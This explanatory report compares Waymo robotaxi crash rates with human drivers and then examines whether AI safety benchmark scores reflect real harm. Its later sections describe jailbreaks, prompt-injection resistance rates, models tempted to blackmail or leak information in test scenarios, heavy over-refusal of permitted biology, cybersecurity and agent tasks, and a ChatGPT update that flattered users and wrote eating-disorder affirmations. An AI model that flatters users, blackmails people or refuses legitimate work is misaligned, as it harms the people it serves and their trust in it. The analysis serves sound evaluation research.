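*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the latest journal article to use this method and covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo did the research itself. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, the study found 96% fewer intersection crashes, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. At today's benchmark rate, human drivers would have about 12 serious crashes over that distance, so an 85% reduction means Waymo had about two. The method used in the table would give an interval of roughly 40–98%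 for that reduction. The extra miles since then have made the result much more precise.

Waymo's headline percentages cover its whole history, so they would change slowly if its driving got worse. About 51 million of the 271.3 million miles date from the second quarter of 2026. If the rate of injury crashes had doubled in that quarter, the reported reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%. Waymo publishes a list of its crashes, so outsiders can check individual periods, though each period has fewer crashes to count.

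### What outside researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, studied the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). The researchers removed incidents that happened off public roads, were not really crashes or involved a human at the wheel. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered yes or maybe for 22%.

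That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. Smart Cities Dive reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is 68% lower, with an interval of about 60–76% if the human rate is treated as exact. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

Judging crashes from descriptions is subjective, and the companies wrote the descriptions. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to apply a similar test to later reports as well. The model classified 47% of crashes where the report form named a police agency as ones nobody would have called the police about, nearly always because the description did not mention police. The IIHS researchers may have missed some crashes for the same reason. But Waymo would have had about 203 crashes at the human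 drivers' rate, so the researchers would have to have missed 139 for the rates to be equal.

The results for individual cities are less consistent. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two studies cover different events and different years. IIHS also used the average human crash rate for the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars spend most of their time and where people crash more. I expect the IIHS method to understate Waymo's reduction in crashes in San Francisco, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

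IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers. According to Collision Repair Mag, that result rests on about 555,000 miles. At the average human rate, a fleet would have about two crashes in that distance, so one crash more or fewer would change the result by half. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports an injury crash rate there 84% lower than that of human drivers.

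One criticism of the injury figures is that many robotaxis are empty when they crash, so they have no occupants to injure. Jang found that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those with driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those with human drivers. When the driverless car had a passenger, the share was 44%. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the gap between driverless cars and human drivers.

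This matters, but it doesn't explain Waymo's result. If Waymo's injury crashes rose in the same proportion, from 28 to 44, its reduction would be about 72% instead of 82%. Removing the correction for unreported crashes as well would lower it to about 59%. Waymo also points out that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell just as much.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), also points out that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, against 8% of human drivers' crashes, and that slow crashes hurt fewer people. It objects that nobody can independently verify Waymo's data because the company's employees produced them. Anyone can match Waymo's crash list against the federal database, but the objection holds for the mileage, where IIHS also had to rely on Waymo's figures.

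*IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of claims, and on repair costs, before its members price automated miles differently. The reinsurer Swiss Re has supplied some of this data in a joint study with Waymo over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims for Waymo than for drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent cars with modern safety features, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

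None of this evidence applies to other robotaxi companies, which don't publish their driverless mileage. IIHS president David Harkey said current data collection "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion.

### How many miles would it take to show fewer deaths?

Suppose deaths happen independently at a rate of λ per mile. The chance of no deaths in *N* miles is then e^(−λ*N*), which falls to 5% when λ*N* is about 3. So after *N* miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*N*.

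The American traffic death rate in 2023 was 1.26 per 100 million miles. It has been between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). To show a rate below 1.26, a fleet would need 3 ÷ (1.26/100,000,000), or about 238 million miles, without a death. By the same calculation, it would need only about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show a rate below Waymo's human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles, which is why the injury results are already clear.

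Waymo passed 238 million miles in the spring of 2026, but each death raises the mileage required, and we can't assume Waymo has had none. The California State Assembly paper says that companies had reported two deaths involving self-driving cars to NHTSA by June 2026, but it doesn't name the companies. IIHS found no fatal crash in the reports up to the end of 2024, so both deaths presumably happened later.

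| Deaths so far | 95% upper bound after 271.3 million miles, per 100 million | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.26 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 238 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 376 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 500 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 615 million |

Even a much safer fleet could easily fail the zero-death test. If its true death rate were half the national rate, it would average 1.5 deaths in 238 million miles and have only a 22% chance of none.

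The national rate is also a poor benchmark for robotaxis. It covers freeways, country roads, lorries and motorcycles, and counts people killed instead of vehicles involved. Waymo has published benchmarks for fatal crashes in its own areas, but says it hasn't yet driven enough miles there for a statistically significant result. Waymo instead includes deaths in its serious-injury category, so they are counted but can't be told apart from injuries.

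At about four million miles a week, the fleet has probably driven around 360 million miles by early December 2026. It would reach 500 million in the summer of 2027, with two deaths if there are no more in the meantime. It is not always obvious whether a death belongs in the count. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died (CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026)). A human driver may well have been entirely to blame, but Waymo's method counts crashes regardless of fault. Its comparison does not yet include Dallas.

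### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving around a stopped bus. Schools in Austin recorded 19 such violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026).

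Waymo finished updating its software on 17 November 2025. In December it filed a formal recall for a fault that could make a car slow down or stop for a school bus and then drive past it. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026).

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, into whether the update had worked in 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). The query is at an early stage and is not a finding against Waymo.

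It is hard to tell from this whether the update helped. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and schools and police had begun to watch for its cars, so the violation count could have risen even if each car had become less likely to pass a bus. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026, which is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time and a citation requires someone to see the violation. Violations per stopped bus encountered would be a much better measure than violations per mile or per month.

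Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, so none of the violations it covers could have affected the crash rate. Counting the violations revealed a danger that the crash rate could not. Collisions with children at bus stops are so rare that a fleet could drive past stopped buses for years before its crash statistics showed the danger. When a Waymo did hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries, the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation into that single crash.

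### Blocked streets and delayed emergency crews

A stranded car affects the crash rate only if someone crashes into it. Waymo's 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 add up to at least 53 hours of standing still, none of which is counted in the crash rate.

Waymos have also got stuck on occasions other than the power cut. On 4 July 2026, dozens were caught in traffic after a fireworks display in the Presidio, a park in San Francisco. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, and one drove over a lit firework with passengers inside. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports no injuries. The mayor took the matter up with the state (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*). In November, Waymo temporarily stopped its service in the city after several cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets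 (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

Human drivers also block streets, especially after fireworks. But the cars in a robotaxi fleet run on the same software, so one unfamiliar situation can stop dozens of them at once, and police have no driver to ask to move each car. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a CNN investigation found Waymo's cars had disrupted emergency responses and had close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. If a patient gets worse because an ambulance had to wait behind a robotaxi, crash statistics will not include that harm.

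The comparison also excludes freeways, because Waymo says it has driven too few miles on them. The good results on city streets are not evidence of how its cars handle freeway construction zones, the problem that led California to bar them from freeways.

### Do these problems cancel the safety gain?

The harm that blocked streets and delayed ambulances cause probably doesn't cancel out Waymo's lower crash rate. Over the 82 million miles Waymo drove in the Bay Area, human drivers would have had about 32 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, while Waymo had two. Blocked streets and delayed ambulances would need to have caused serious harm about 30 times to cancel that difference, and none of the inquiries into Waymo has reported anything close to this. Nobody routinely traces what happened to patients whose ambulance was late, but 30 such cases in one city would be hard to overlook.

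A better objection is that Waymo's estimate of "841 fewer" injury crashes treats every robotaxi mile as replacing a mile driven by a person. Some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or walked, and roughly half of Waymo's miles in California up to September 2025 carried no passenger. If only half of the fleet's miles replaced human driving, there would have been about 330 fewer injury crashes. The fleet would have added injury crashes overall only if fewer than about 18% of its miles replaced human driving.

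The delays are therefore a separate harm, and it falls on different people. Passengers and other road users benefit from fewer crashes, while someone waiting for a fire engine gets only the delay. A city could reasonably welcome the cars and still insist that they clear the road for emergency crews, just as it could accept that they reduce injuries overall and still refuse to tolerate a single one passing a stopped school bus.

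The self-driving case is not an example of crash outcomes getting worse while scores stayed good. Disengagement counts were a weak measure of the driving process, but the company that topped the ranking later had a good crash record. That doesn't show the ranking was reliable, since Cruise also did well on disengagements. Disruption is the one outcome that may have got worse, because many more robotaxis are on the streets than in 2023. Whether they also get stuck more often per mile is unknown, since California's first regular counts for paid service begin with July 2026.

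## Does a high AI safety benchmark score mean less harm?

Researchers could compare Waymo with human drivers because robotaxi crashes leave police reports and insurance claims. Bad advice from a chatbot rarely leaves a public record, and AI developers instead rely heavily on benchmarks, standard sets of test prompts they can run before releasing a model. A high score on a safety benchmark shows that the model responded acceptably to those prompts. It may also mean less harm, but none of the studies below tested that, and a model that does well on one benchmark can do badly on another.

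### How a benchmark produces a score

A typical safety benchmark has a fixed list of prompts and a method for judging the replies. HarmBench, one of the best known, has 400 prompts that ask for help with harmful things such as cybercrime, chemical weapons or harassment. A tester sends each prompt to the model and gives the reply to a judge, which is often another language model with written grading instructions. The judge marks the reply safe or unsafe.

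The *refusal rate* is a compliance score that measures the share of requests a model declines. Testers also try *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that disguise or reframe a harmful request to get round the model's training. They often report a second compliance score, the *attack success rate*, which is the share of jailbreaks that obtain harmful help.

The choice of judge can change the score a lot. An older method searches the reply for phrases that usually begin a refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compares this with judging what the reply does. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini had a refusal rate of 32.8% by phrase search but a judged rate of 20.9%, because it often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers anyway. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had a rate of 7.0% by phrase search but a judged rate of 11.5%, because it words its refusals more conversationally.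 GPT-5 mini therefore refuses almost five times as often as Opus 5 by phrase search, but less than twice as often by the judged rates.

### Two system cards from September 2026

Developers publish their scores in *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes tests in seven languages and 16 policy areas. Anthropic tested the model on its own and on claude.ai, the company's consumer product, which adds written instructions for the model.

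| Claude Fable 5.1 | Model alone | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that got a harmless response | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 0.34% |
| Child safety: single harmful requests that got a harmless response | 99.90% | 99.98% |
| Child safety: longer conversations handled appropriately | 84% | 100% |

The instructions on claude.ai reduced the failure rate on harmful requests from 5.33% to 0.47%. A score therefore describes a model in a particular product, and another company that builds on the same model with different instructions may get a different result. The form of the test also matters, as the child safety rows show. In the longer conversations, a simulated user gradually steers the model towards something harmful. These tests use different prompts and grading from the single-request tests, so length alone may not explain the gap, but anyone who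 saw only the 99.90% score would have missed the model's weakness in longer conversations.

Fable 5.1 scored 94.67%, lower than the 96.34% scored by Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's previous release. Most of the difference came from questions about illegal drugs. In one scenario, the model refused to give an injection dose but then explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic, which grades conservatively, counted many such replies as failures even though they discouraged drug use. In such cases, a lower score could go with less harm, because this advice might prevent an infection in someone who was going to inject anyway.

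OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's replies and actions stay within OpenAI's policies. A model can pass by giving a safe partial answer instead of refusing. Nearly every recent model passed OpenAI's earlier tests, so the company built this one from difficult real conversations that its existing models had not handled well. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average use. GPT-6 Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across these tests.

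OpenAI also tested *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads while working for someone else. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. The failure rate fell 18-fold, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of succeeding, at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed 88% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a company may block someone who makes hundreds of them. OpenAI accounts for repeated attempts in one of its jailbreak tests, which the model passes only if it withstands every attempt in a series.

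Both companies ran their main tests on harmful requests without the extra filters and monitoring that protect their products. The scores may therefore make the products look more dangerous than they are. Readers also can't compare the two companies' scores, because the companies used different prompts, policies and judges.

### What 210 benchmarks measure

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They searched conference papers and preprints for keywords such as "safety", "bias" and "privacy", then read and classified the benchmarks by hand. They found no new patterns after 160 benchmarks, but continued to 210 to make sure.

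| What the benchmark does | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a fixed set of test data | 186 | 89% |
| Tests only risks that are already known and understood | 170 | 81% |
| Uses a pass/fail rate as its main or only score | 166 | 79% |
| Tests single exchanges instead of conversations | 143 | 68% |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Gives a principled reason for those levels | 14 | 7% |

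The 81% is less worrying than it sounds, because developers should test for known dangers and can't write prompts for dangers nobody has thought of. Another 33 benchmarks search for new versions of familiar risks, for instance by generating jailbreaks automatically, and two found behaviour that nobody had anticipated. The figure becomes a problem when people take a good score as evidence that a model is safe in general.

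Reliance on pass/fail rates is a more serious problem. Suppose two models each fail 20 of 1,000 prompts, one by writing crude insults and the other by giving people usable instructions for making a poison. Both score 98%. A benchmark could avoid this by grading severity, but most of the 36 benchmarks that do so base their levels on the researchers' own judgement or a language model's labels, or give no reason for them. Yu and colleagues add that halving a toxicity score would not necessarily halve the harm, because nobody has checked how the scale relates to what happens to people.

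Fixed test data make results repeatable, but they also let developers train a model on similar prompts until the score rises. The score may then stop being a good measure of safety, as Goodhart's law predicts. To guard against this, OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an automated attacker that it had not used to produce training data.

Yu and colleagues say their counts indicate trends and are not precise measurements. The review also gives every benchmark equal weight, whether leading developers use it or hardly anyone does, and it doesn't cover the private tests that make up much of a system card.

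### From a refusal rate to an exposure rate

A refusal rate also ignores how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose a simple adjustment:

adjusted frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests that are of this kind

The result estimates the share of all requests that are harmful and that the model doesn't refuse, so it resembles Meta's prevalence. Yu and colleagues took refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku from the AIR 2024 benchmark and the frequency of each kind of request from WildChat, a collection of about a million logged interactions with ChatGPT. Claude 3 Haiku dates from March 2024, so the results illustrate the method but are no guide to current models.

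| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Not refused, per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The table in the paper's main text swaps the refusal rates and results between its last two rows. With those refusal rates, the formula would give about 1,500 per million for violence and 9,000 for sexual content. The figures above follow the paper's appendix, which has the correct rates.

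Claude 3 Haiku was about nine times as likely to fail to refuse a sexual request as a request about self-harm. Because sexual requests are also far more common, about 1,000 times as many of them got through.

The adjustment can change the ranking of models when the categories are added together, although Yu and colleagues write that it preserves the ranking. It does preserve it within one category. On a simple average of these four categories, Claude 3 Opus refused 85.1% of requests and Meta's Llama 3 8B refused 82.9%, so Opus looks safer. After the adjustment, Opus would fail to refuse about 20,000 of every million requests and Llama about 13,700. The order reverses because Opus refused fewer of the sexual requests, which are by far the most common.

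Whether this makes Llama safer depends on how severe each kind of harm is, which the formula leaves out. Many people would consider one harmful reply about self-harm worse than hundreds of sexual stories. If one such reply were about 1,000 times worse than one sexual story, the first and last rows of the table would represent equal harm. A simple average weights every category equally, while the adjustment weights each by how common it is. Neither set of weights comes from asking people what they value, so both could be wrong.

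The adjustment has other limits. WildChat's users may differ from those of other products, and people may phrase harmful requests differently from the benchmark's prompts. The refusal rate also doesn't measure whether an answer was harmful, since a model that doesn't refuse may give a useless answer or a good one. This limit matters most for self-harm, where a person may need a careful conversation and a flat refusal could leave them worse off while improving the refusal rate.

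Yu and colleagues go further in two worked examples. One expresses severity in dollars by estimating what copyright violations might cost a platform with 1,000 daily users and 3.65 million requests a year. They assume that about 1% of requests, or 36,500 a year, are jailbreak attempts. At the 0.6% failure rate that HarmBench found for GPT-4 Turbo, 219 of those succeed. If 0.2% of the successes lead to a lawsuit, that is 0.44 lawsuits a year, and at typical damages of $31,591 the expected cost is about $14,000, which they round to $10,000. With damages of $2.9 million, near the top of the range, the expected cost would be about 90 times as high at the same failure rate. The estimate is very rough, partly because it treats every jailbreak attempt as a request for copyrighted text.

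The other example is a test of how well models respond to teenagers with mental health problems. It uses a scale designed for assessing therapists, so it measures the help a user receives as well as the harm avoided. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both fell short of a good response in 12.5% of cases. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Yu and colleagues assume that ChatGPT reaches 59% of teenagers and Claude 3%. The burden estimate is useful for deciding which product to fix first, but it would be a poor reason for a parent to prefer one model, because the difference comes mostly from popularity.

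Even these numbers estimate exposure rather than injury. The language model that graded the replies agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 sampled items. Not every disagreement would change a good response into an inadequate one, but with this much disagreement, small differences between models are hard to trust.

### Does HarmBench measure one thing?

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it is named after. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined the construct validity of HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run by Stanford University. Four of the leaderboard's five sets of tests include harmful requests, so they might measure a model's tendency to refuse such requests. Three of the four were of little use for comparing the leaderboard's 81 models, because their average pass rates were between 92% and 94%. The average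 on the fourth, HarmBench, was 67%, which left enough variation to study.

Of HarmBench's 398 usable prompts, 199 are direct harmful requests, 99 are harmful requests within a longer context, and 100 are requests to reproduce copyrighted text. If a single tendency to refuse explained the results, one number per AI model and each prompt's difficulty should predict which prompts the model passes. Stewart and colleagues fitted statistical models to 80% of the results and predicted the other 20%, using five different splits. Three numbers per AI model, one for each prompt type, always gave better predictions than one.

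Log-loss, a measure of prediction error, fell from 0.322 for the best single-number model to 0.258. This is roughly equivalent to raising the probability assigned to the correct result from 72% to 77%. One overall number therefore already predicts a good deal, though not everything.

The copyright prompts differed most from the rest. Stewart and colleagues suggest that passing them depends largely on whether the model memorised the text during training, not on whether it recognises a harmful request. The combined score could therefore mislead someone choosing a model. A model that refuses all 298 other prompts but reproduces every copyrighted text would score 74.9%, the same as one that reproduces none but helps with 100 harmful requests.

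Without the copyright prompts, using two numbers still gave better predictions than using one in all five splits. But the improvement was small: log-loss fell from 0.293 to 0.278, which is like giving the actual outcome a probability of about 76% instead of 75%. Reporting copyright separately would probably solve much of the practical problem, although direct and embedded requests also seem to test slightly different things.

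Stewart and colleagues also compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with similar overall tendencies to refuse. The two groups still differed on 13 prompts, but matching models separately on each type of prompt reduced that number to one. Some apparent differences between the developers may therefore come from combining unlike prompts in one score. However, the comparison covers only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, and models from the same developer resemble one another.

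The findings apply to HarmBench as HELM Safety scores it. Two language models graded each reply, and Stewart and colleagues counted a reply as a pass only if both models gave it full marks. HarmBench's own scoring method might produce a different pattern.

### Safety or general ability?

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that apparent progress on safety benchmarks can reflect progress in general ability. The title refers to presenting a more capable model as a safer one. If a safety score rises whenever models become more knowledgeable, a developer can report safety progress without doing any safety work.

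In July 2026, Wang, Han and colleagues returned to this question in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, using four benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell from records of past agent behaviour if that behaviour was safe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test resistance to prompt injection, and AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. The researchers tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on each benchmark, though only five could be scored on AgentDojo. The other three benchmarks ranked the same 18 models very differently.

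| Model (1 is safest) | AgentHarm | InjecAgent | R-Judge: safe records recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Mistral Large | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

Llama 3.1 8B came first on AgentHarm, second to last on InjecAgent and last on R-Judge. These benchmarks test different behaviour, so a company can't treat the result of any one of them as a measure of a model's safety in general. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it is incompetent. That might partly explain the result for Llama 3.1 8B, which is a small model. But it can't fully explain the ranking, because Mistral Nemo did even worse than Llama on a test of scientific knowledge and scored only 0.35 on AgentHarm.

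On R-Judge's main score, a program that labels every record "unsafe" beats five of the 21 models with valid results. The score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, the program catches all of them and 52.7% of its warnings are correct, which gives it an F1 of 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69. The program would be useless in practice because it would stop every agent from doing anything.

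Wang and colleagues found that the link between safety scores and general ability depends on the measure. They used rank correlations, which run from −1 for opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones. R-Judge's F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, which fits the safetywashing finding. The share of safe records that models correctly identified as safe, calculated from the same answers, had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU.

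In fictional scenarios that tempted models to blackmail someone or leak information, more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. In a larger group of 40, the correlation was −0.16, but the data are not enough to tell whether the relationship really changed. The later work therefore supports the warning in *Safetywashing* for some measures but not as a general rule, because a safety score may rise with ability, fall with it or hardly depend on it.

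The clearest positive result was for AgentHarm, whose scores, adjusted for general knowledge, had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks in a separate test. Both tests measure willingness to help with harmful requests, so they should agree. Still, the correlation suggests that AgentHarm measures more than general knowledge and that its results carry over to at least one other setting.

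These results come from few models. In an early group of seven, scores on AgentHarm and R-Judge seemed to trade off, with a correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02. Wang and colleagues also ran each model only once per benchmark, and the 0.72 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.97.

### What a refusal rate hides

A model that refused every request would have a perfect refusal rate on harmful prompts, but it would help nobody. That rate doesn't measure *over-refusal*, which is the refusal of harmless requests.

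Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmful requests and 50,000 harmless ones on sensitive subjects, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. A lenient version refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the harmless ones. A strict version refuses 99% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. The strict version helps with 10 harmful requests instead of 50, but it refuses 2,500 harmless ones instead of 50. That is about 61 more unnecessary refusals for each harmful answer it avoids, which might be justified for requests about biological weapons but not for requests about insults. In both cases, the strict version scores higher on refusing harmful requests.

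Developers now often report over-refusal too, but the result depends heavily on the prompts and on which parts of the product they test. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, at 0.09% for the model alone in its September tests. But *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports a rate of 23.6% on OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless prompts that look suspicious. A separate filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts, and the model refused another 6.2%.

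Both figures can be right. Anthropic tested the model without the filters, which accounted for almost three-quarters of the refusals on OR-Bench-Hard. The prompts in that benchmark are also unusually difficult, so ordinary users will be refused far less than 23.6% of the time. But people whose work regularly involves the subjects of those prompts may be refused much more than 0.09% of the time, and it makes no difference to them whether the model or a filter refuses.

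Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of Fable 5.1, refused far more work in some areas than in others. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long assignments. Another evaluator, Vals AI, found that it refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. The product could pass refused work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so users sometimes still got an answer. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's filters make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch, but that it still accepts some blocking of harmless requests as a margin of safety.

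A model that handles harmful requests more safely may refuse more harmless ones or fewer. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones. A score on harmful requests alone would show an improvement in both cases, so telling them apart also requires the refusal rate for harmless requests on similar subjects.

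### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks can reveal a fault before anyone gets hurt. Anthropic's tests showed that Fable 5.1 had become worse at handling questions about drugs, and reviewers read the conversations to find out why. OpenAI retests new models against jailbreaks that worked on earlier ones, so that an old weakness doesn't return unnoticed. Developers can also repeat a fixed test after changing one part of a system to check whether its behaviour improved.

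*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety and concluded that benchmark scores remain useful evidence if readers know how testers obtained them. Comparisons are most reliable when one tester runs every model in the same way, because companies use different judges and allow attackers different numbers of attempts. Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that their results for older models may not match those in earlier system cards.

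Benchmarks can also stop distinguishing between the best models. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, covering many subjects besides safety, in which 29 had largely done so. They also cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a reader can't tell a small improvement from chance. On a test of 400 prompts, a score of 95% has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

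A developer usually learns more from a failed test than from a passed one. A harmful reply proves that the model can produce it, but a model could give a thousand safe replies and still respond harmfully to other prompts. The main exception is a reply wrongly graded as harmful, as may have happened with some of the advice on safer injection.

None of these studies compares benchmark scores with harm that people suffered while using the models. Wang and colleagues checked the agent benchmarks against other tests but acknowledge that none of those tests estimates harm in actual use. Yu and colleagues estimated exposure by combining test results with assumptions about users. A higher score could plausibly mean less harm, since a model that refuses to explain how to make a poison doesn't help a would-be poisoner. But that person may find the instructions elsewhere, and someone with a harmless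 question may lose help they needed. Measuring the net effect would require evidence from products in use.

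## Has an AI product passed its checks and served its users worse?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that had done well in most of the company's tests, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people and encouraged bad decisions. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI publicly explained what it had tested and what it had missed, but the company has not published any measurement of the harm. Other researchers have measured what happened to people who used AI products, but mostly without a record of how those products did on their checks.

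### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, a model that ran ChatGPT at the time, on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was *sycophantic*, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as single-mindedly pursuing human approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites an exchange from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about going hungry, and ChatGPT wrote them.

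OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several *reward signals* rate them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The signals measure things like whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The weight of each signal affects how the trained model behaves.

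The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In a shorter account earlier the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

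Before the release, OpenAI checked the update in four ways.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests that can block a release | Mostly malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not block it |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
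| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | How the model feels in use | Some said it felt slightly off |

None of these tested for sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was researching emotional reliance, but that research had not become part of the release process. OpenAI also had not told the hands-on testers to look for sycophancy, and some of them were more worried about the model's tone and style. It therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and the unease of a few experts. It relied on the numbers and later said that this was the wrong decision.

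The user trial was a weaker check than it looks, because OpenAI judged the model partly by thumbs-ups after training it to earn more of them. OpenAI could expect a good result whether or not the replies had become more useful. This is a simple case of Goodhart's law, and a larger trial with the same measures would probably have produced the same result with more confidence.

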